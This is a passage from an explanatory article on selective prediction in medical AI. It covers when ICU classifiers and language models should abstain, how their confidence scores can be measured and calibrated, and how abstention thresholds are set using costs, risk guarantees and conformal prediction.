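| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0 |
| MedFuse with a reweighted loss | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9 |

Every ordinary model scored worse with abstention. MedFuse fell from 0.739 to 0.705, even though its overall calibration error was only about 2 points. The fall was larger for stroke and related conditions, from 0.856 to 0.560, although the calibration error there was 0.9 points.

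In Lechuga López and colleagues' averages, the model that used records alone lost more from abstention than MedFuse did (0.056 against 0.034) and ended up with a lower score. These averages don't support their claim that combining records with X-rays substantially degrades selective prediction.

Temperature scaling made no difference because it left the order of the patients unchanged. It divides all the log odds by the same number. With two classes, entropy depends only on how far the log odds are from zero, so this changes the entropies but not their order, and a rule that rejects the most uncertain 20% rejects the same people. The patients' risks also stay in the same order, and AUROC depends only on that order.

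### The researchers' explanation

Lechuga López and colleagues blame miscalibration that differs between classes. They calculated calibration error separately for patients with and without each condition. For MedFuse, the error averaged 49 points among patients with the condition and 9 points among those without it. In MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra, conditions with higher error among the patients who had them tended to have worse results under abstention. The researchers conclude that the models are overconfident about the rarer class and that the low overall calibration error hides this.

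But their measure comes out high for rare conditions even when the predicted risks are perfectly calibrated. Suppose 6.3% of patients have a condition, and a model gives every patient a risk of 6.3%. The model labels everyone "no condition" with 93.7% confidence. For patients who have the condition, all of these labels are wrong, so the calibration error is 93.7 points. For the other patients, all of the labels are right, so the error is 6.3 points. MedFuse's errors for upper respiratory disease, which 6.3% of the training patients had, were 92.1 and 5.5 points, very close to those of this uninformative but calibrated model.

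So the 49 points mostly reflect how often the models miss patients with the condition, which is a weakness but not miscalibration in the usual sense. A more useful check would group patients by the label the model gave them, because a doctor who sees a prediction doesn't know the patient's true class.

### An alternative explanation: rare conditions

Entropy is highest at a predicted risk of 50%. When a condition is rare and hard to recognise, few patients have predicted risks above 50%, so the patients with the highest entropy are also those with the highest risk. Rejecting them removes the patients the model picked out as being at high risk. The invented example below shows this effect in a perfectly calibrated model.

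| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 40 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 |
| 2% | 600 | 12 |

The AUROC for all 1,000 patients is 0.81. If the model abstains on the 100 with the highest entropy, all at 40% risk, the AUROC for the rest falls to 0.70. But abstention still reduces the share of wrong labels, as selective prediction is supposed to do. The model labels every patient "no condition" unless it abstains, and the share of those labels that are wrong falls from 8.2% to 4.7%. The 100 patients it abstains on also include almost half of those who have the condition, and a doctor would now look at them.

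When a condition is common, many patients have risks well above 50% and many well below it. The patients with the highest entropy are then in the middle of the risk ranking, and removing them leaves two groups that are easier to tell apart.

Pugnana and Ruggieri had already described this problem in *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022), mostly with financial data. They proved that abstaining within a particular range of scores never lowers the AUROC on the cases used to find the range, and they built a method that places the range in the middle of the ranking. They compared it with the usual rule of rejecting the least confident predictions, using a dataset of borrowers, 6.7% of whom got into financial distress. As coverage fell from 99% to 75%, AUROC fell from 0.861 to 0.738 under the usual rule and rose from 0.868 to 0.904 under their method. But the usual rule gave more accurate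 labels on the cases it accepted, so a developer can't expect one rule to give both the best ranking and the most accurate labels.

### Testing the two explanations

If rarity is the cause, abstention should improve results for common conditions and worsen them for rare ones. MedFuse's results for individual conditions fit this closely. Selective AUROC was higher than ordinary AUROC for all 8 conditions present in more than 28% of patients, and lower for 15 of the 17 rarer ones.

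One of the two exceptions supports the explanation that rarity matters only because it usually keeps predicted risks below 50%. Only 11% of patients had conduction disorders, which are faults in the heart's electrical system, but the model detected them unusually well from X-rays, perhaps because pacemakers are visible. It could therefore give many of these patients high risks with low entropy, and abstention did not remove them. The other exception, chronic kidney disease, affected 23% of patients and was close to the dividing line.

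The reweighting experiment is more informative. Lechuga López and colleagues retrained the models so that errors on patients with the rarer conditions counted for more. This raises a model's predicted risks for those conditions, as if they were more common. MedFuse ranked patients about as well as before (its ordinary AUROC went from 0.739 to 0.742). But a predicted risk of 50% now fell nearer the middle of the ranking for rare conditions, so the model abstained on different patients. Selective AUROC rose for all 17 of the rarer conditions and fell for all 8 of the common ones, where the 50% point had probably been well placed already. For stroke and related conditions, it rose from 0.560 to 0.872.

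Meanwhile, the predicted risks became less accurate. Overall calibration error rose from 2.1 to 4.9 points with ordinary bins, and from 2.9 to 20.3 with bins of equal size. The ordinary bins probably understate the increase because they appear to sort predictions by confidence in the label. Errors from overconfident "ill" labels and underconfident "not ill" labels can then cancel out, as the errors for the two age groups did earlier. For heart attacks, which about 9% of patients had, the Brier score worsened from 0.080 to 0.208. Giving every patient a 9% risk would have scored about 0.08.

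Raising everyone's predicted risk reduces the calibration error among patients with each condition, whether or not the original risks were too low. So although reweighting cut that error from 49 points to 8, as Lechuga López and colleagues' explanation requires, the drop is weak evidence for it. Their correlation across conditions is weak evidence too, because the measure is itself higher for rarer conditions. The model that used only X-rays is also hard to reconcile with any explanation based on ordinary calibration, because it had by far the highest overall calibration error of the untreated models, yet abstention harmed it least.

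Rarity therefore explains these results better than miscalibration does, although miscalibration may still contribute. Most patients have a low risk of any rare condition, and they dominate the overall calibration error, so the few high-risk predictions could be badly wrong without affecting it much. A developer could test for this by recalibrating the risks for each condition on held-out data and repeating the experiment. If rarity is the main cause, most of the falls in AUROC should remain. Reporting the error rate among accepted patients would also help, because a fall in AUROC does not by itself show that the model abstained on the wrong people.

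Reweighting alone is a poor fix for a hospital because doctors would see risks that are far too high. Recalibrating the reweighted model would correct the risks, but it would also move the highest entropy back to the patients at the top of the ranking and undo much of the gain. It is better to show doctors the calibrated risk and set the range of scores for abstention separately, instead of assuming it should be centred on 50%.

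## When a language model states its confidence in words or numbers

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Their answers to medical questions usually come without a confidence score, but developers have four main ways to get one.

### Four ways to get a score

Suppose a doctor describes the woman with chest pain to a language model and asks for the most likely diagnosis.

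| Method | What it measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a percentage | The number the model writes about its own answer | Text only |
| Read the token probabilities | How much probability the model puts on the tokens of its answer | The model's internals, or a service that reports the probabilities |
| Sample repeatedly | How often separate runs give the same answer | Text only, but several runs |
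| Offer "I don't know" | Whether the model picks that option over an answer | Text only |

A stated percentage is text like the rest of the answer, so nothing guarantees that it matches the model's accuracy. The request can also be ambiguous. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* describes how older models responded when asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 on X-rays of children's wrists. GPT-4o mostly gave high numbers with "yes" (a fracture) and low numbers with "no", as if the number were the predicted risk of a fracture rather than its confidence in the label. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 90 for 99.4% of the images.

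Token probabilities are easiest to use with multiple-choice questions. The model computes a raw score ℓ for the letter of each option, and the probability of option i is

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) + …)

*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) includes example answers from a medical model of the same name. On one exam question, the model assigned the five options probabilities of 8%, 41%, 12%, 26% and 13%, and the 41% option was correct. On another, it assigned 85% to smoking as the cause of a fetus's poor growth, but the correct answer was rubella.

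When the answer is free text, its probability also depends on wording, because synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability between them. The probability can also mislead when the model reasons before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested a Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on and off. Correct answers tended to have higher probabilities when reasoning was off, but wrong answers did when it was on.

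Sampling agreement comes from asking the same question K times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens:

agreement = (runs that give the most common answer) / K

Agreement among a language model's sampled answers comes from one fixed model, so unlike agreement among retrained classifiers, it can't show how much the answer depends on the training cases. Both kinds of agreement overstate certainty when the same mistake recurs. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), the sampling-based confidence of Qwen3-VL-32B on a set of questions about medical images averaged 100%, but only 80% of its answers were right. Its confidence scored 0.5 at ranking wrong answers below right ones, no better than chance.

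When a model can answer "I don't know", the developer gets a decision instead of a score. This is convenient, but it leaves the developer no threshold to adjust if the model abstains too rarely.

Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared 27 variants of the first three methods in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, and 16 of those variants needed the model's internals. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model may therefore have to rely on stated percentages, sampling agreement or abstention.

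### Abstention on exam questions

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether language models abstain when they should. They took about 1,000 questions each from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, and AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. They also made a second version of each question by having GPT-4.1-mini identify and remove its most important clue. They ran both versions with and without an added option to abstain. They tested about 20 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and four OpenAI models, of which GPT-4.1 (April 2025) was the most accurate.

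The table shows results for six of the open models on MedQA, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Complete question, no abstain option: correct | Complete question, abstain option: abstained | Clue missing, abstain option: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 3% | 53% | 4% | 43% |
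| Phi-4 | 69% | 1% | 52% | 3% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 13% | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60% | 8% | 41% | 13% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 38% | 25% | 49% | 26% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53% | 1% | 41% | 1% | 58% |

Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 were the most accurate of the six models, but they hardly ever abstained, even when they were wrong on more than 40% of the questions. The evidence for OpenAI's models is weaker than the paper suggests. Its tables give these models an abstention rate of exactly zero in every test, including tests with no abstain option, for which the tables give no figure for the open models. The zeros may therefore mean that nobody measured abstention for OpenAI's models.

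The option to abstain did help some models. On complete questions, Qwen2.5 7B went from 54% correct and 46% wrong to 38% correct, 24% wrong and 38% abstentions. Per 100 questions, it lost 16 correct answers and avoided 22 wrong ones. Abstaining at random on the same number of questions would have lost about 21 correct answers and avoided about 17 wrong ones, so the model's choices were only slightly better than chance.

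Machcha and colleagues also report that adding the option increased models' uncertainty more than removing the clue did. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. Larger sets mean more uncertainty, but adding an option leaves room for larger sets even if the model is no less sure. The claim also fails for the most accurate model, GPT-4.1, whose sets grew more when the clue was removed, as a sensible measure of uncertainty should. Without step-by-step reasoning, its average set on MedQA grew from 1.94 answers to 2.05 with the option and to 2.65 without the clue.

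Larger models did not consistently abstain more. Among the Qwen3 models, the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) abstained on 39% of the questions with a missing clue, the 8-billion-parameter model on 13% and the 14-billion-parameter model on 28%. The smallest also abstained on 41% of the complete questions, so it was not responding to the missing clue. Turning on the Qwen models' reasoning mode slightly reduced abstention.

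The researchers conclude that more elaborate prompts made little difference. Their test of step-by-step reasoning was weak because the prompt asked for an explanation but also told the model to output only the option. Adding four worked examples, some with "abstain" as the right answer, affected some models more than the overall result suggests. When a clue was missing, the examples raised Qwen3 8B's abstention rate from 13% to 29%. Its wrong answers fell from 46% to 34%, and its correct answers fell by about 5 points. Qwen2.5 7B abstained less with the examples, and its rate fell from 49% to 22%.

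The basic prompt also included the instruction to "make your best effort and select the correct answer", which discourages abstaining. A prompt that described the consequences of a wrong answer might have produced different results.

Abstaining is not always right when a clue is missing, so the researchers asked human annotators to judge 49 such questions. The annotators thought a clinician would defer, ask for more information or order tests in 38 of them. The Qwen models abstained on 5 of those 38 (13%) and on 2 of the other 11 (18%). The annotators therefore agreed with 5 of the 7 abstentions (71%), but would have agreed with 78% of abstentions made at random. Seven abstentions are far too few to show that the models did worse than chance, but they provide no evidence that the models were more likely to abstain when deferring was appropriate.

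### Stated percentages compared with accuracy

To be useful, a model's stated confidence should be lower when its answer is wrong. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested this by having ChatGPT and Gemini check recordings of the heart's electrical activity for a blocked artery. ChatGPT's mean confidence was 75.1% when it was right and 72.7% when it was wrong. Gemini's figures were 93.9% and 92.7%. Both differences were statistically significant but too small to help a doctor tell right answers from wrong ones.

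Gemini's Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always giving 50%. Because Gemini's confidence was so high, a score of 0.40 implies that it was wrong on nearly half the recordings.

Results on exam questions are mixed. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best-calibrated confidence percentages on medical questions but ranked third for accuracy. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. Larger versions of GPT-5 were better calibrated than smaller ones. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant correlation between ChatGPT-5's confidence and its accuracy (−0.09). These findings can both be true, because a well-calibrated model isn't necessarily more confident in its correct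 answers than in its wrong ones.

Some newer models may state too little confidence. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. Claude's calibration error was 25 points and Gemini's was 8, yet their Brier scores were almost the same (0.104 and 0.109). A calibration error of 25 points adds at least 0.25², or 0.063, to the Brier score. That leaves only about 0.04 for Claude, the score expected if about 96% of a model's labels were right. Claude was probably usually correct but understated its confidence, which recalibration could fix.

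In mental health, a model that is underconfident on average can still be overconfident in important cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gave a model cases with features of Alzheimer-type disease, depression or both. In most conditions, all its answers were right and its stated confidence was 75% to 85%, so it was underconfident overall. When the features conflicted in moderate Alzheimer-type cases, its mean confidence was still 73%, but only 4 of 9 answers were right. Nine answers are too few for a precise estimate, but these are the cases in which a psychiatrist would most want a warning.

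Words are even harder to compare than percentages. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) tested two systems, Direct and PsyCIDRA, that produce psychiatric diagnoses with a confidence category. Direct was right in 31 of 46 reports marked "high" (67%), and PsyCIDRA was right in 41 of 60 marked "moderate" (68%), so Direct's "high" meant about the same as PsyCIDRA's "moderate". PsyCIDRA was right in all 5 of its "high" reports, but 5 are too few to show how reliable that category is.

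Reading class probabilities doesn't solve the problem in mental health either. In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) trained language models as classifiers and had them abstain on the least certain cases. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is no better than abstaining at random and 1 is perfect. Abstaining by highest class probability scored 0.53 for depression in essays but only 0.01 for depression in social media posts. For anxiety it scored 0.16, 0.02 and −0.29 on three datasets. The last two figures for depression and anxiety are very uncertain, but they give a clinic little reason to rely on the method.

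### Predicting a patient's future

A language model that is well calibrated on medical exam questions may be poorly calibrated when it predicts what will happen to a patient. An exam question has one right answer, which a model with enough medical knowledge could give with nearly 100% confidence, but whether a patient will die in hospital may remain uncertain however much the model knows. Lee and colleagues show how large the difference in calibration can be within one model.

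MedJev, released in October 2026, has 9 billion parameters and runs on a laptop. It reads a question or a patient's record and outputs probabilities for the possible answers without writing any text. The researchers built it from a version of Qwen3.5-9B, with extra training on hospital notes. They tested it "zero-shot", meaning without training it on labelled examples of each task. Some test outcomes came from patient records at one US medical centre.

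| Task | Performance | Calibration error (points) | After recalibration on local cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA exam questions | 72.5% correct | 3.9 | – |
| Diagnoses from published case reports | 55.5% correct | 7.1 | – |
| Death in hospital | AUROC 0.926 | 28.6 | 0.7 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | AUROC 0.688 | 19.1 | 2.7 |
| Readmission within 30 days | AUROC 0.671 | 27.2 | 2.4 |
| Admission from emergency triage | AUROC 0.745 | 14.7 | 4.1 |

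MedJev ranked patients by their risk of death about as well as XGBoost trained on up to 1,000 local cases (0.902). But its average predicted risk was 31%, and only 2.6% of the patients died. A doctor could use it to decide whom to see first, but its percentages are too high to repeat to a family.

The extra training used notes from the same hospital database as the test, and the researchers don't say whether they left out the test patients' notes. Any overlap probably doesn't explain the good ranking, since the original Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.899.

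Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error without changing the ranking. According to the paper's abstract, 50 to 200 labelled patients were enough to reduce the error for deaths to 0.7 points. The errors in its detailed results are larger, at about 3 points with 50 labels and between 1.4 and 6.4 points across the yes-or-no outcomes with 200.

Even an error of 3 points is poor for such a rare outcome, because a model that gave every patient a 0% risk of death would have a calibration error of only 2.6 points. A random sample of 50 patients would contain one or two deaths on average, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none, so 50 labels provide almost no information about how steeply risk should rise with the model's score. A hospital that knows its overall death rate could probably remove much of the error without any labels, by shifting all the predicted risks so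 that their average matches that rate.

Recalibrating a model on one task can make its calibration worse on another. When researchers adjusted MedJev's confidence using MedQA questions, its calibration error on diagnoses from case reports rose from 7.1 to 11.2 points.

They also tested selective prediction on exam and diagnosis questions. Accuracy generally rose as coverage fell, and was higher than the original Qwen model's at most coverage levels. They did not report the same test for deaths or readmissions, where the results would be harder to interpret because, as the intensive-care study showed, the least certain cases of a rare outcome are often the patients at highest risk.

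When a language model predicts a future outcome, agreement among its sampled answers has the same weakness as agreement among retrained models, because every run might answer "will survive" for a patient with a 30% risk of death.

### Whether a percentage adds to sampling agreement

The best evidence that it does comes from Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They tested three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on exam questions from many subjects. Each run produced an answer and a percentage. The combined score was

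combined = ½ × agreement + ½ × average percentage among runs that gave the most common answer

The table gives the error ranking, averaged over the three models.

| Score | Health (818 questions) | Psychology (798 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage, 1 run | 0.699 | 0.681 |
| Percentage, 8 runs | 0.743 | 0.737 |
| Agreement, 8 runs | 0.718 | 0.725 |
| Combined, 2 runs | 0.762 | 0.755 |
| Combined, 8 runs | 0.779 | 0.786 |

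Two runs with the model's stated confidence percentages ranked errors better than eight runs without them, partly because agreement between runs produces many ties. With two runs, agreement can only be 50% or 100%, and even eight runs will all agree on many questions. The percentages can separate the tied answers.

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* reports a similar but less clear result for newer models. With 20 runs per case, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's calibration error was 28 points for its average percentage, 30 for majority agreement, and 19 for a "Top Weighted Score", which apparently combines the two. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and better calibration doesn't show that the combined score was any better at ranking wrong answers below correct ones.

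Althoubi gives the strongest evidence on the other side. He combined eight runs by vote, giving more weight to confident answers. In 280 comparisons across eight models and five sets of exam questions, no weighting significantly beat a simple majority vote. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time and was right in only 56.3% of the remaining cases. The reasoning mode also made wrong answers more alike, which makes agreement between runs weaker evidence that an answer is right. On one set of difficult science questions, two wrong answers from the same Qwen3 model matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without it.

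These results conflict less than they seem to because Althoubi tested whether confidence helps to choose an answer, while Del and colleagues tested whether it helps to identify answers that are probably wrong. If all eight runs give the same wrong diagnosis, weighting them by confidence can't change it, but a doctor could still be asked to review the case if the stated percentage is low. Althoubi's signals included token probabilities and the model's check of its own answer, but not a stated percentage.

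The benefit also depends on the model and the task. A percentage that hardly varies, like Gemini's on the heart recordings, can't add anything. Ren and colleagues found that some ways of asking for confidence worked relatively well on medical consultations, but on cases from MedQA they were much worse than token probabilities or agreement between repeated runs. The models had to name a diagnosis after seeing between 1% and 100% of the information about each patient. An early diagnosis can fit everything the patient has said so far and still be wrong, so repeated runs may agree on it too soon.

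Their own method, MedConf, looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and has the model list which ones the patient's account supports, contradicts or leaves out. With Llama 3.1 on one set of consultations, its score for ranking errors was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. That average includes weak methods, so it is easy to beat. Unlike a percentage, though, a list of missing symptoms shows the doctor what to ask next.

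## Choosing when the model should abstain

A confidence score leads to abstention only once someone has set a threshold. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe three ways to choose one. A developer can assign a penalty to each kind of error and to abstaining, then minimise the total. If nobody can agree on the penalties, the developer can fix an acceptable error rate and have the model label as many cases as possible within that limit. A clinic with a limited number of specialist appointments might instead fix the share of cases the model must label, then minimise the error rate at that coverage.

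### Thresholds from costs

Suppose a clinic decides that a false alarm costs 2, a missed illness costs 10, and passing the case to a doctor costs 0.5. The units don't matter, only the ratios. For a patient with predicted risk p, the expected costs are

label "ill": (1 − p) × 2

label "not ill": p × 10

abstain: 0.5

The label "ill" is at least as cheap as abstaining when (1 − p) × 2 ≤ 0.5, and "not ill" is when p × 10 ≤ 0.5. Rearranging gives the general rule:

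"ill" if p ≥ 1 − (abstention cost ÷ false-positive cost) = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75

"not ill" if p ≤ abstention cost ÷ false-negative cost = 0.5/10 = 0.05

Between 5% and 75%, the model abstains.

| Predicted risk | Cost of "ill" | Cost of "not ill" | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.94 | 0.30 | 0.50 | "Not ill" |
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Abstain |
| 30% | 1.40 | 3.00 | 0.50 | Abstain |
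| 80% | 0.40 | 8.00 | 0.50 | "Ill" |

If both kinds of error carry a penalty of 1, this rule becomes Chow's rule from 1970. With unequal penalties, the abstention range is no longer centred on 50%. The model abstains on the woman with chest pain, whose probability of illness is 30%, even though the label "not ill" has a 70% chance of being right.

As the penalty for abstaining rises from 0.5, the two thresholds move towards each other, and they meet at a risk of 16.7% when the penalty reaches 1.67. Above that penalty, abstaining is no longer worthwhile, and the model should label everyone, using 16.7% as its only threshold.

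The penalty for abstaining should include the doctor's own mistakes. If the doctor who receives the case misses one illness in ten, the penalty becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 × p, or 0.5 + p. The lower threshold rises only slightly, to 5.6%, but the upper one falls from 75% to 50%, because handing over a patient who is probably ill now includes the risk that the doctor misses the illness.

The rule assumes that the predicted risks are calibrated. If a model predicts a 4% risk for a group of patients of whom 10% are ill, the rule labels them all "not ill" at a true average cost of 1.0 per patient, twice the cost of abstaining. Recalibration therefore matters more here than in the intensive-care study, where temperature scaling didn't change which patients the model rejected. Because the cost thresholds are fixed, temperature scaling can move a patient across one. With T = 2, it turns a risk of 3%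 into 15%, which changes the output from "not ill" to an abstention.

Agreeing on how heavily to penalise errors and abstentions is usually harder than doing the arithmetic. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, and doubt that anyone could set sensible penalties for its errors and handovers. Many developers start from a performance target instead.

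### Searching for two thresholds

Ko, Kline and colleagues (2025) studied when autism classifiers should abstain in *Abstention and Threshold Identification for Uncertainty Management in Clinical Decision Tools*. They collected short videos of 1,031 children, 588 of them autistic, from parents, clinics, a charades game and YouTube. Clinicians, students and crowd workers rated 30 behaviours in the videos. The researchers wanted noisy data so they could see how much abstention could help under poor conditions.

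The researchers fed the ratings into four logistic regression models that their group had trained earlier on records of formal autism assessments. With a single cut-off of 0.5, the models were right for 62% to 72% of the children. The researchers chose the model with the most balanced sensitivity and specificity, which uses six behaviours, and replaced its cut-off with a lower and an upper threshold. A child scoring below the lower threshold is labelled "not autistic", a child scoring above the upper one is labelled "autistic", and the model abstains on the rest. An authorised autism device works in the same way. The researchers tried every pair of thresholds from 2,000 evenly spaced values, about two million pairs.

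For each limit on abstention, they kept the pair with the highest Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1.

| Abstention allowed | Thresholds | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 66.5% | 71.3% | 0.378 |
| Up to 10% | 0.40 and 0.55 | 71.4% | 72.3% | 0.437 |
| Up to 20% | 0.37 and 0.69 | 69.9% | 78.3% | 0.482 |
| Up to 30% | 0.30 and 0.75 | 74.5% | 78.8% | 0.532 |
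| Up to 40% | 0.19 and 0.71 | 85.9% | 70.5% | 0.564 |
| Up to 50% | 0.16 and 0.85 | 86.4% | 74.9% | 0.613 |

When the model could abstain on up to 30% of children, its sensitivity and specificity both improved by about 8 points. These figures exclude the children on whom it abstained. The published percentages imply that the model correctly flagged just over 300 of the 588 autistic children, compared with 391 when it labelled everyone.

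The search can also target reductions in one kind of error. With up to 30% abstention, holding specificity at its original 71.3% raised sensitivity to 79.2%, and holding sensitivity at about its original level raised specificity to 83.1%. Maximising J does not control which of the two improves, which is why specificity in the 40% row is slightly lower than with no abstention.

Every pair of thresholds also implies how bad each type of error is compared with an abstention. If the model's scores were calibrated, thresholds of 0.30 and 0.75 would be best for someone who thinks a missed case is 3.4 times as bad as an abstention and a false alarm is 4 times as bad. Few people screening for autism would consider a false alarm the worse error. These ratios are only illustrative because the researchers did not recalibrate the scores for the new videos, but a clinic could do this calculation with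 any published pair of thresholds before adopting it.

### Two claims that don't match the results

Ko and colleagues write that reaching 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity takes roughly 20–30% abstention, but they appear to have misread their own chart. That target needs a J of 0.60. The highest J in the table is 0.532 with up to 30% abstention and 0.564 with up to 40%, so even 40% is not enough. Only the 50% row exceeds 0.60, and its specificity is below 80%.

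The claim about predictive values looks wrong too. Ko and colleagues say the model can reach a negative predictive value of 95% and a positive predictive value of 75% while abstaining on fewer than 20% of children. The counts implied by their tables suggest that a positive predictive value of 75% needs an upper threshold of about 0.4. Roughly 440 children scored below that. Abstaining on 206 of them (20% of the sample) would leave more than 230 labelled "not autistic", and that label would be right for only about 77% of them. This matters because the researchers propose using the model to rule out autism and shorten waiting lists.

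### Choosing and scoring on the same children

Performance on other children would probably be somewhat worse than the table shows, because the researchers chose the thresholds and measured performance on the same 1,031 children. They acknowledge this. The pair of thresholds that performs best in a search can do so partly because it happens to suit the children in the sample.

Suppose ten pairs of thresholds all have a true J of 0.50, and someone tests each on a separate group of children large enough to give a standard error of 0.03. The best of the ten will show a J of about 0.55 on average. In the autism study, this upward bias is likely to be smaller because neighbouring pairs labelled mostly the same children, so their results were correlated. The models were also fixed in advance, and the search adjusted only the two thresholds. Still, the bias makes the 80% target harder to reach than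 the table suggests.

The usual remedy is to choose the thresholds on one set of children and report results on another, or to use cross-validation if there are too few children to split.

### A guaranteed limit on the error rate

Developers can use separate test data to measure how well one threshold performs. Geifman and El-Yaniv designed an algorithm that chooses a threshold with a guaranteed limit on selective risk. The developer sets that limit, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails.

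1. Sort the m held-out cases by confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle, and count the n cases above it and the e errors among them.
3. Calculate b, the highest true error rate that is still plausible given those results.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to label more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the search range each time.

The bound b is the solution of

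sum over j from 0 to e of C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ / k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n, and k is the number of thresholds the search tries, log₂ m rounded up. If the true error rate were b, the chance of seeing e errors or fewer would be only δ/k.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 held-out patients, wants an error rate of at most 5%, and accepts a 5% chance (δ) that this guarantee fails. The model got 6 of the 300 patients above one threshold wrong, an observed error rate of 2%. If the hospital had chosen that threshold beforehand, the upper bound on the true error rate would be 3.9%. But the search tries 10 thresholds, so each is allowed only a tenth of δ, and the bound rises to 5.1%. This is just above the target, so the algorithm moves to a stricter threshold. Dividing δ this way corrects for the search, a correction the autism study didn't make.

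The guarantee holds no matter how poor the confidence score is, but if the score ranks errors badly, the algorithm reaches the target only at low coverage or not at all.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method in 2017 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Their network got about 6.5% of the images wrong when it labelled them all. Using about 5,000 held-out images, they could guarantee an error rate below 1% while labelling 79% of new images, with a 0.1% chance that the guarantee would fail. The measured error rate was 0.92%. Few clinical studies have 5,000 cases to hold out, and smaller samples support only weaker guarantees. Even if the model makes no errors, a hospital needs 59 accepted cases to show that the error rate at one pre-chosen threshold is below 5%, with a 5% chance of failure.

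A limit on the overall error rate can also hide the errors that matter. If 2% of people are ill, a model that labels everyone "not ill" meets a 5% limit without abstaining, but it misses every ill person. A hospital can avoid this by setting a separate error limit for each label.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible labels and controls a different error rate, which is how often that set leaves out the true label. The software can then abstain unless the set has exactly one label.

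Take 19 held-out patients with known outcomes and a target of 90%. For each patient, compute

nonconformity score = 1 − (probability the model gave to the true label)

A high score means the model gave the true label a low probability. The next step is to sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With n = 19, that is position 18. If the four highest scores are 0.41, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.81, the 18th is 0.62. A new patient's set then includes every label with a score of 0.62 or less, that is, every label the model gives a probability of at least 38%.

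The woman with chest pain has a 70% probability of "not ill" and 30% of "ill", so her set contains only "not ill". A man with a predicted risk of 45% gets both labels, so the software abstains. If the 18th score had been 0.30, a label would have needed a probability of at least 70%, and the man's set would have been empty.

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 19, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 are sorted. The chance that it falls in the first 18 is therefore 18/20, or 90%. This holds for any model, even a badly calibrated or inaccurate one, but a bad model will produce more sets with both labels.

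Researchers call the share of sets that contain the true label "coverage", but this differs from coverage in selective prediction, so "inclusion rate" is clearer. In this example, every patient gets a set and about 90% of the sets contain the true label, but these figures don't determine what share of patients get a single label.

With two classes and one threshold, conformal prediction abstains in the same way as an ordinary threshold on the highest class probability. The software abstains on everyone with a predicted risk between 38% and 62%. Conformal prediction adds a principled way to choose the width of this range, but the range is still centred on 50%.

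### Separate thresholds by class or age

A single threshold can leave ill patients poorly protected when illness is uncommon. If a proportion π of patients are ill and the sets miss the truth for 10% of everyone, all of those misses could fall on ill patients. The inclusion rate among ill patients is therefore only guaranteed to be at least

1 − 0.10/π

In a group where 22.8% of patients died within two years, overall coverage of 90% guarantees only 56% coverage among those who died (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*).

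The remedy is to compute one threshold from the ill patients' scores and another from the healthy patients'. Suppose these are 0.92 and 0.40. The label "ill" then enters the set if the predicted risk is at least 8%, and "not ill" enters if it is at most 40%. The software therefore labels people below 8% "not ill" and people above 40% "ill", and abstains in between. The abstention range is now lopsided, as it is under the cost rule. Each class also has its own guarantee, which for ill patients means that at most about 10% will get "not ill" as their only label.

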